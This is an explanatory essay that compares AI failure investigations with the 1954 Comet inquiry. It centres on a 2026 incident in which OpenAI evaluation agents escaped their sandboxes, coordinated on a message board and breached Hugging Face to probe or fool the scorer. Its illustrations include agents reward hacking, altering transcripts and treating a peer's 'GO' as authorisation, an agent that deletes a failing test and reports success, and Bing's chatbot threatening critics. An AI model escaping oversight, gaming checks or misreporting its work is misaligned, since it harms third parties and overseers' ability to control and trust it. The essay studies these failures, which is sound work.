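# Whether AI developers understand their systems' failures well enough to learn from them

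## How AI systems are trained and what learning from a failure requires

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots, coding assistants and most other AI products of 2026 run on such models. Companies train them on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, which matters when something goes wrong. After a bridge collapses or an aircraft crashes, engineers look for the cause and remove it from later designs. Some critics say AI developers cannot do the same because they don't know why their systems work or why they fail. Others reply that engineers can learn from a failure without that knowledge, and a third group says the main obstacle is companies' procedures and records. All three groups can cite an incident in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging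 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model contains a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The network takes in numbers that represent the words so far and outputs a probability for every possible next word. These probabilities also depend on a second set of numbers, called weights. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. Researchers cannot choose good weights in advance. They start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, and then give the model a great deal of text and the single objective of predicting the next word.

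Take the words "The capital of France is". An untrained network might give "Paris" a probability of one in 50,000. The training algorithm turns the error into a single number, the loss L, which is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. For one in 50,000 the loss is about 10.8; for nine in ten it is about 0.1. The algorithm then works out for each weight w how the loss would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

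new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step, which the developers choose. A single step changes very little, but training continues until the model has made trillions of predictions. Developers call this stage pretraining. The fact about Paris gets into the weights without anyone typing it in, because weights that encode it predict the text better.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so more training follows. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the stages for one model of 16 billion weights: pretraining, further training on a different mix of data, an extension to longer texts, training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring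 attempts more likely. For a programming task, the score might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Improvements in AI increasingly come from the stages after pretraining, according to the international scientific review that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises.

A score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code works. The plan appeared in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

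An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Ezell and colleagues cite one that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable. Developers connect the model to its tools with ordinary code, called scaffolding, which passes on the model's commands and returns the results as new text. They also write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives at every use. A transcript is the record of one run, including the agent's actions and, if the developer keeps it, the written reasoning.

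People write the code for an AI system's network and training, select the data, set the rewards, and draft the system prompt and scaffolding. Only the weights come from training. When the fault is in a part that people wrote, it can be easy to find. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, which an engineer can read and undo.

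The weights contain no such line. Developers can print out every weight and record the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. But these numbers "don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine put it, and they help little in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### The Comet crashes of 1954

Older branches of engineering have an established practice of learning from failures, and the de Havilland Comet is one of its best-known cases. The Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its day, so the cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. Every flight pressurized the cabin and then depressurized it.

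On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services. A committee of engineers listed possible causes, with fire the most likely, and had the fleet modified to address them. The British airworthiness board wrote to the minister that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", but admitted that nobody had established the reason for the crash (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, *Report of the Court of Inquiry*, 1955). The committee's list included metal fatigue, in which metal cracks after thousands of repetitions of a load it could easily bear once, but the committee was thinking mostly of the wings. De Havilland had put a section of cabin through 18,000 pressurisations the year before, and its designers believed this had ruled out fatigue in the cabin.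 Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, which had undergone the same checks and modifications, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

The government then gave the whole problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Both aircraft had broken up near the top of their climb, and many of the causes suspected earlier looked unlikely because the modifications had not prevented the second crash. The investigators put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights in a tank and filled both tank and cabin with water. They simulated repeated flights by pumping more water into the cabin and releasing it, while hydraulic rams bent the wings as gusts would. According to a newsreel commentary in the Learning on Screen archive, five minutes of testing reproduced three hours of flying. The investigators used water because it barely compresses, so a failing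 cabin would only split. A cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, almost certainly destroying the evidence of where the failure began.

The cabin split from the corner of a window after 1,830 more of these flights, about 3,060 in all. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, so a crack had been there for several pressurisations before the cabin split. Gauges near the corners of similar windows then indicated a peak stress of more than 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had estimated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal and a poor guide to the stress at the edge itself.

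So a Comet cabin could fail from fatigue early in its life, but only the wreckage could show whether the Elba aircraft had failed that way. The navy searched the seabed with underwater television cameras and by the end of August had recovered about 70 per cent of the structure. Smears of cabin paint on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole. The investigators also worked out where loose pieces would have come down, and an Italian fishing boat trawled up part of the cabin roof, which had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near a window corner.

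One expert witness, Mr Tye of the airworthiness board, remained unconvinced that fatigue was the cause, because the aircraft tested in the tank had lasted about 3,000 flights and the two lost aircraft only 1,290 and 900. The investigators answered that the fatigue lives of structures built to the same drawings can differ by a factor of nine or more. The court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba. For Naples, where the sea was too deep for salvage, it said only that the same cause was "at least possible".

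Before the test in which a section of cabin lasted 18,000 pressurisations, de Havilland had loaded the same section to twice its working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, and so reduced the stress there in every later cycle. Without knowing it, the company had tested a cabin section that would outlast the cabins in service. The court thought this at least partly explained the test result.

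De Havilland promised to use thicker metal around the cabin and to redesign the windows. A 1956 British rule, quoted in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin that had not been used in earlier strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as the Comet 4. Research on the old model continued after that. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes fatigue tests on one of several Comet fuselages set aside for the purpose.

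Until the late 1950s, aircraft designers aimed for a structure that would not crack during its planned life. According to *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016), the Comet and other cases showed that their fatigue calculations were not good enough for this, and airliner designers adopted the "fail-safe" principle. Under this principle, the structure must also survive a large crack long enough for an inspector to find it, which protects passengers even if the designers guess wrong about where a crack will start.

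### The steps, and how they carry over to AI

The work on the Comet had seven steps: detecting the failure, keeping records of it, reproducing it, finding a cause, changing something, checking the change, and passing the lesson on. The order can vary. BOAC changed the aircraft before anyone had found a cause, and it had no good way to check the result except by flying.

Detecting the failure was easy in 1954, but it can be the hardest part with an AI agent, because an agent that has failed may report success. Instead of wreckage, investigators examine the transcript, the exact version of the weights, the system prompt and the tool logs. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents usually lack these records, because reporting is voluntary and a chain of thought can be sensitive.

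Reproducing the failure is in one way easier than it was at Farnborough, because copies of a model are identical and no two Comets were. But a language model normally picks each next word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same starting point can lead to different runs. One rerun without the failure therefore proves little, and engineers have to run the agent many times and measure how often it fails.

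Checking whether a change works requires testing it on something similar to what is in use. De Havilland got this wrong in 1953. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they trained a model on a handful of bad cases and then tested it on the same ones. Passing the lesson on means getting people who were not there to behave differently, as the 1956 rule required aircraft makers to do.

### Four kinds of explanation

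Finding the cause of a failure can involve more than one task, because a failure can have several true explanations. In an invented example, a company asks an agent to repair a fault in its billing software. When one test keeps failing, the agent deletes it, runs the others, and reports that all tests pass. A week later, a customer receives a wrong bill.

A *behavioural explanation* is an account of which inputs and conditions cause the failure. To find one, engineers restart the agent from the same point a hundred times, then vary one thing at a time. Suppose it deletes the test in 40 runs when the instruction reads "make all tests pass", and in 3 when the instruction adds "if you cannot, say so". The engineers can now reword the instruction or block the agent from changing test files. The water tank test provided this kind of knowledge about the Comet by showing how many cycles it took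 for a split to form at the window. A behavioural explanation does not establish what happens under conditions that nobody has tried.

A *training explanation* identifies the data or rewards that taught the model to fail in this way. Perhaps the developer's reinforcement learning gave full marks whenever the tests ran without an error. A deleted test produces no error, so deleting tests earned full marks, and the algorithm made the model more likely to do it. This would be reward hacking that the model learned in training and continued in use. The developer would need to change the reward, for instance by scoring the code against a hidden copy of the tests, and train the model again. The nearest equivalent for the Comet is the drawing of the window, though an engineer can see the corner in the drawing.

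A *mechanistic explanation* describes the computation inside the model that produced the failure. Researchers in the field of interpretability look for such explanations in a model's weights and activations. They might find a pattern of activations that appears just before the agent removes a check, and find that the agent stops removing checks when they suppress the pattern. Engineers could then edit the weights behind the pattern, or build an alarm that goes off when it appears. The equivalent explanation for the Comet was the stress at the window corner and the crack growing from a bolt hole.

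An *organisational explanation* covers the decisions, procedures and missing safeguards that let the failure happen. Investigators would ask why the agent had permission to delete tests, whether anyone compared the number of tests before and after, and whether another team had seen the same trick in spring and told nobody. In response, an engineer or manager can change permissions, reviews and the rules for releasing a system. Aviation investigators have long worked this way. One of their schemes, which Ezell and colleagues describe, runs from the unsafe act through its preconditions and supervision to the organisation.

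Ezell and colleagues instead divide the causes of agent incidents into flaws in the system, conditions in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understands or decides. They concede that these categories overlap, and advise putting each factor wherever that best helps to find a remedy. The four explanations above also overlap, and factors can be sorted among them in the same way. All four could hold at once in the billing case, and a company in a hurry might well stop investigating once it found the problem with permissions.

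How much an investigator can learn also depends on access. Anyone who can run the agent under controlled conditions can look for a behavioural explanation. A mechanistic explanation requires the weights, a training explanation requires the data and rewards, and an organisational explanation requires access to the company's staff and files. For many leading models, only the developer has all of these. Even developers who publish their weights often withhold the rest. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model releases, found that 27 offered the weights but little of the code and data behind them, while 14 offered substantially more. The audit covered only pretraining, so a release could be among the 14 without disclosing a reward like the one in the billing case.

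## What two investigations of the Hugging Face breach explained

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI put every agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have had no open connection to the internet or to other agents. It left out several of its public products' safeguards to see the most the models could do.

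From 8 July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet and left one another messages on a shared internal service. OpenAI had not intended them to do either. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert inside OpenAI set off a separate investigation, and a day later staff connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

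Two accounts of the causes came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, along with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarised the report and added some findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated on behalf of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

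### Two investigations with unequal access

OpenAI had full access to the evidence, including the weights, the training data and rewards, the logs, and its own staff. It reviewed the evaluation runs and the reinforcement learning that had shaped the models, using automated monitors to search the chains of thought, actions and outputs of millions of runs. It also ran some new experiments and had CrowdStrike, a security company, check key findings. But OpenAI was investigating itself, and it had tuned the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew from the incident. Such a search is good for counting known kinds of misconduct but may miss unfamiliar ones.

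Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The researchers also could not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question METR had included in its own recent proposal for independent investigations. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check it. OpenAI could redact anything in the researchers' report that was not already public. The researchers state that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

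The researchers' material improved a great deal over the course of their work. On their first visit they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, they tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found matching transcripts for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found matches for roughly 30 per cent, so most of the relevant activity was missing from the set.

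For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, for any ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. When the researchers sampled another 100 messages, they could link 99 to an agent in the set. They estimate that they had collected a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They discovered only on this visit that agents had altered parts of some transcripts, apparently as small tests. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its sample would have left out most of the event.

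Three people could not read all this in six days, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They handed most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lying by the analysis agents, but doubt they would have caught it.

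The outside researchers also could not rerun the event. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI restricted access to the model after the incident, so the researchers could not query it at all. They had most of the evidence from the event, but they could not test the model as the Comet investigators had tested a second aircraft in a water tank.

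### Impossible tasks, long runs and other agents

Both investigations produced a behavioural explanation. The most striking figures concern tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved:

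(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The link is strong, but it is still unclear how the impossible tasks caused the trouble. An agent stops working once it solves its task, so one with an impossible task can run for days and has far more time to come across a message board. If that is the main reason, limiting running time might prevent much of the trouble even with the impossible tasks left in.

The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the 22 per cent that no model had solved. The two figures may count slightly different things, or models may earlier have received credit for impossible tasks by getting the flag in some other way. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it checked only whether the flag was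 correct.

OpenAI's second factor is persistence. It gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than customers can buy, and the agents with more reasoning joined the message board more often. This is better evidence than the figures on unsolved tasks because OpenAI, not the agents, set the amount. But agents with more reasoning also run for longer, so they could have joined more often either because they grew more reckless or because they had more time to find the board.

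The third factor is the influence of other agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent soon joined in. Many had written in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that stopped for this reason. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and resumed. A few agents refused to take part. The outside researchers searched all their transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

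Judging by these accounts, the board probably turned many separate attempts at cheating into one large attack. Neither investigation could show how much the board mattered, because neither reran the agents without it. Researchers have since made such comparisons with other groups of agents.

OpenAI did run one experiment in which it changed the conditions and measured the effect. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the plain system prompt it uses for research models with the system prompt and scaffolding of a commercial product. The tendency to compromise such systems could be less than a hundredth as high under the commercial settings.

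This result is important because it suggests that the misconduct depended on the agents' instructions and surroundings as well as their weights. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested. It names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also changed the prompt and the scaffolding together, so the result does not show which of them made the difference. Even a hundredfold drop might not have been enough. If it had applied directly to the 700 agents that took part in the attack, about seven would have remained, and any one of them could have passed a discovery to hundreds of others through a shared board.

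### What the agents were looking for at Hugging Face

The two investigations reached different conclusions about the agents' aim. OpenAI's technical report describes a familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

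Their main argument is that agents had little need to steal answers from Hugging Face, because three days earlier, within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They held back because they believed a correct flag would not be enough. Some agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. The task instructions also stated that other approaches would fail. An agent that had already seen the flag by another route expected the scorer to find this in its transcript and disqualify it. Hugging Face seemed a promising place to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues about the scoring.

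The belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got the flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they had generated and received full marks without attacking another company.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and identify each agent's motives, of which there could be several. The analyst found that 97 agents had expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It also recorded a general interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials 66 times, and in helping other agents 21 times. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

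These percentages are rough. The researchers had no time to inspect the labels closely, and they note that the two leading motives are hard to tell apart, because an agent could want an old transcript for its solution or for what it revealed about the scoring. The labels also depend on the agents' written chains of thought, which are not always a reliable guide to what drives a model.

OpenAI's summary brings the accounts closer together. It still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, but adds that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because they were reasoning about how the scorer would judge them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a statement to Fortune in which METR and Redwood maintained that the scorer was the main reason. The timing supports their view,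 because a search for answers poorly explains why agents that already had the answers kept going, though it may well describe a minority of the agents.

How to prevent another breach depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for solutions, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by keeping solutions where no agent can reach them. If they were trying to understand the scorer, that would do little, and the easiest remedy might be to describe the scoring accurately. Neither investigation tested this, but OpenAI could do so by telling one group of agents that only the flag counts and another that the method counts too. The first group would probably still cheat by submitting flags it had generated, but it would have less reason to attack anyone.

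### What training had rewarded

Only OpenAI could look for an explanation in the training, and it found a plausible one. During reinforcement learning, some agents had received high scores for behaviour much like that seen in July. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent went outside the interface, took control of other parts of the computer and was also rewarded.

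Broken tools and faulty settings made some training tasks impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. On 8 May, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on the internet, which it was not allowed to access. It kept trying, and eventually tried and failed to break through the restriction. So the models had already met tasks they could not complete by permitted means, and had sometimes earned a reward for using forbidden ones. They then met many more such tasks in ExploitGym.

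OpenAI's monitors also found that, during part of one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the systems around them increasingly often in ways that were out of bounds. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that this behaviour grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which had taught the models that working with other agents is beneficial. The research model was also still in training in May and June, when an earlier message board already existed, so some of its training took place in conditions that OpenAI had meant to exclude.

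This evidence is consistent with the idea that training taught the model to behave as it did in July, but does not prove it. A model may also probe more as it becomes more capable, because more of its attempts succeed. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the faulty rewards and see whether the behaviour still appeared. It reports no such experiment, and writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in the evaluation.

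Other models behaved in similar ways, which complicates any explanation based on a single training run. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, but that share is weak evidence of how inclined it was to misbehave, because OpenAI has not published how many GPT-5.6 Sol agents it launched. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, which was trained differently after pretraining, took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI found improvised communication in the training of several models, so their behaviour may have a common cause, but OpenAI has not shown that it does.

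Some of OpenAI's remedies depend on the training explanation being right. It is expanding its use of automatic graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They give credit for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for clarification. It is also building training tasks in which agents should distrust instructions from sources without authority. Other changes, such as stronger sandboxes, would help whatever the cause was.

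### The warnings of May and June

The organisational explanation begins well before July. OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped the runs or warned the people who would later handle the July incident.

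On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. It continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity crashed the service late on 4 July.

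The next day's investigation showed that agents had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not then know that the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. But another team had seen such a board in May, and responders had identified a message board eight days earlier.

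The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had internet access and a new board. The people in charge had repaired the faults they knew about and restarted before they understood the failure, as happened when the Comet returned to service in March 1954. But unlike those responsible for the Comet, OpenAI already had much of the missing information somewhere in the company.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it writes that they "should have". Neither document explains why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, who heard about the board from the team that saw it in May, or what the people who approved the restart knew. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these matters. Wijk and colleagues could not look into them, so no outsider has examined OpenAI's explanation of its own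 decisions.

Before the incident, OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the chains of thought from many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not from these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should do especially well on this case.

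An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The 27 June alarm reached the right people, and they worked out what was happening, but the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rule, when an alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the failure to act more directly than better detection would.

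The exact prompt that the agents received is also missing. Forlini notes that OpenAI left it out of its report and did not respond to a question about it, and Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms. This makes the behavioural explanation harder for outsiders to test, because the wording may have helped persuade the agents that the scorer would check their method.

### The explanation that neither investigation attempted

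Neither report gives a mechanistic explanation. Both investigations relied on what the agents wrote and did, and neither describes examining the research model's internal activations. Nobody has shown, for example, whether the model represented the attack on Hugging Face as forbidden when it went ahead, or whether the same internal process caused the cheating in training and the cheating in July. Evidence of a shared process would support OpenAI's training explanation far better than a resemblance between two trends.

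The material for such a study still exists. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and moved its weights to restricted storage. When Wijk and colleagues asked for access, OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either. The restriction is a sensible safety measure, because this model had driven most of the attack, but it also prevents anyone from restarting the agents at the point where they first found the message board, changing one condition and seeing what they do.

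## The case that developers understand too little to learn from failures

Some critics of the AI industry would say the biggest gap in both investigations is the lack of a mechanistic explanation. In their view, a developer who cannot say what happened inside the model does not know why it failed, and should expect it to fail again in some other way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, hold a strong form of this view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book, argues that an AI much more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. Most of the book concerns future systems, but its argument starts from the claim that developers do not understand the systems they have now.

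That claim has two parts: developers do not know why their systems work, and they do not know how they fail. People can know one without the other. De Havilland's engineers knew why the Comet flew, but not that its cabin would split at a window. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and still learned which doses were dangerous. Knowing how a system fails is what matters for learning from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers lack this knowledge largely because they do not know why their systems work. Without knowing what a part does, developers cannot tell when it will do something else.

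### "Grown, not crafted"

The book sums this up by calling AI systems "grown, not crafted". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, explains the comparison behind the phrase. Parents know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Likewise, engineers know how to train an AI system but cannot tell from the resulting weights how it will behave.

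In *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe in detail Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they chose because anyone can inspect its structure and weights. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a table that assigns each one a list of 16,384 numbers, so the table alone has about 2.1 billion weights. The lists for a piece of text then pass through 126 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens, so the model can treat "right" differently after "turn" and after "you were". A network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a prediction of the next token.

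People designed all of this, but they did not choose the 405 billion weights. Soares read out the first 32 numbers for the word "right", which took about two minutes. Reading the whole list would have taken him more than 17 hours, and he still would not have known what meaning the numbers encode.

Developers sometimes cannot explain even the parts of a model that they designed. Llama's layers use a formula called SwiGLU, which researchers found by testing many variants. In their paper, they offered no explanation for its success and attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Yudkowsky and Soares quote this joke in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* and say that people who improve these designs often admit they have no idea why the improvements work. They call their chapter on how companies try to make AI safe "An Alchemy, Not a Science", a label that other researchers dispute.

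The comparison between training an AI and growing a living thing has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training to natural selection, but Kraus objects that no engineer oversaw evolution, pausing it to check the results, adding test cases and making changes. AI developers can do all of this, and they can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, which no parent can do with a child. So a grown system may be opaque and still be much easier to experiment on than an animal.

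### Knowledge at the wrong level

Engineers can write down every operation a language model performs, but in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is knowledge at the wrong level of abstraction. Their example is a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds in a bend. The laws of physics govern every atom in it, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. The arithmetic in a language model corresponds to the physics, and nobody has a good explanation of the model at the level that corresponds to the gears.

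Soares made the same point in an interview with Yascha Mounk. He said people understand the process that adjusts the numbers but not how the finished machine talks, and that if it threatens a reporter, "we can't figure out exactly why".

Knowing a model's architecture does not amount to understanding the model, but more detail is not always better. The Comet investigators explained the crash at Elba with a crack and a stress measurement, and did not need a theory of how atoms in the metal separate. The right level of detail depends on what the engineers want to fix. For some AI failures, a behavioural explanation might be enough.

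### Deep Blue, Chicago Pile-1 and Chernobyl

Yudkowsky and Soares use three older machines to show what understanding would look like. One is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant, and predicted with some confidence how changing one would affect its play. The engineers could not predict every move, or they would not have needed the machine. But if it had played badly, they could have looked for the number or rule at fault.

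They write that research on the inside of AI models has not reached "even one-thousandth of that level of understanding". They say they stand by this figure but did not calculate it, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because understanding has no agreed unit. They also guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. The range is so wide that these numbers are best read as an expression of the authors' pessimism about the field as it stood in about early 2025.

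Their second machine is Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in December 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes a stack of 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide under the stands of a university sports ground. It had no containment building, and high school dropouts did much of the stacking. The authors argue that it was safe because Fermi knew the rules it would follow.

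When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next, then after n generations the original number N₀ has become

N = N₀ × kⁿ

The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi announced in advance which withdrawal of the control rod would take k above 1, and said the radioactivity would then climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000, before he shut the pile down.

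Fermi had brought k to only 1.0006, and he knew how close he was to disaster. A small share of the neutrons appears after a delay, which slows the reaction enough for people to control it. At about 1.0065, the reaction can sustain itself without the delayed neutrons, and it runs away faster than anyone can respond.

This example supports the argument because experience with smaller piles would have been misleading. A smaller pile stays below k = 1 and settles down, so someone who had only added bricks and watched what happened would reasonably have expected the next pile to settle too. Fermi used theory to predict that it would not, before he had seen a pile behave that way.

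But the pile is an example of avoiding a failure, and shows little about how to learn from one. A better example is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which the authors raise against their own argument. The explosion was three times as powerful as the bomb's designers expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. A good theory did not protect them from a serious surprise, but it did let them use what they learned. Once they knew how lithium-7 behaved, they could include it in the calculations for any later bomb. An AI developer who finds a surprising behaviour has no comparable set of equations to correct.

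The third comparison is with Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a safety test in 1986. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that its operators at least had a manual, but the manual was less useful than this suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the reactor's design made it unstable at low power. Some specialists knew this, but the Soviet authorities kept it secret even from the operators, who then did exactly the wrong thing.

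The comparison still holds in one respect, since somebody could have written the missing warning, but nobody could write the equivalent page for a large language model. However, Chernobyl is poor evidence that understanding prevents disasters, since the knowledge existed and people died because an organisation hid it.

### Bing and "Sydney"

Soares's remark about an AI that threatens a reporter fits an episode from February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, at first only for selected testers. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Kevin Roose (2023) described a two-hour conversation with it in the New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The chatbot called itself Sydney, its code name during development. It declared its love for Roose and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. Kahn (2023) reported in *Why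 Bing’s creepy alter-ego is a problem for Microsoft—and us all* that it had threatened to release damaging personal information about a journalist and a security researcher who had criticised such systems.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) that the trouble arose in long sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft introduced both explanations with the words "We believe" and described no test of either.

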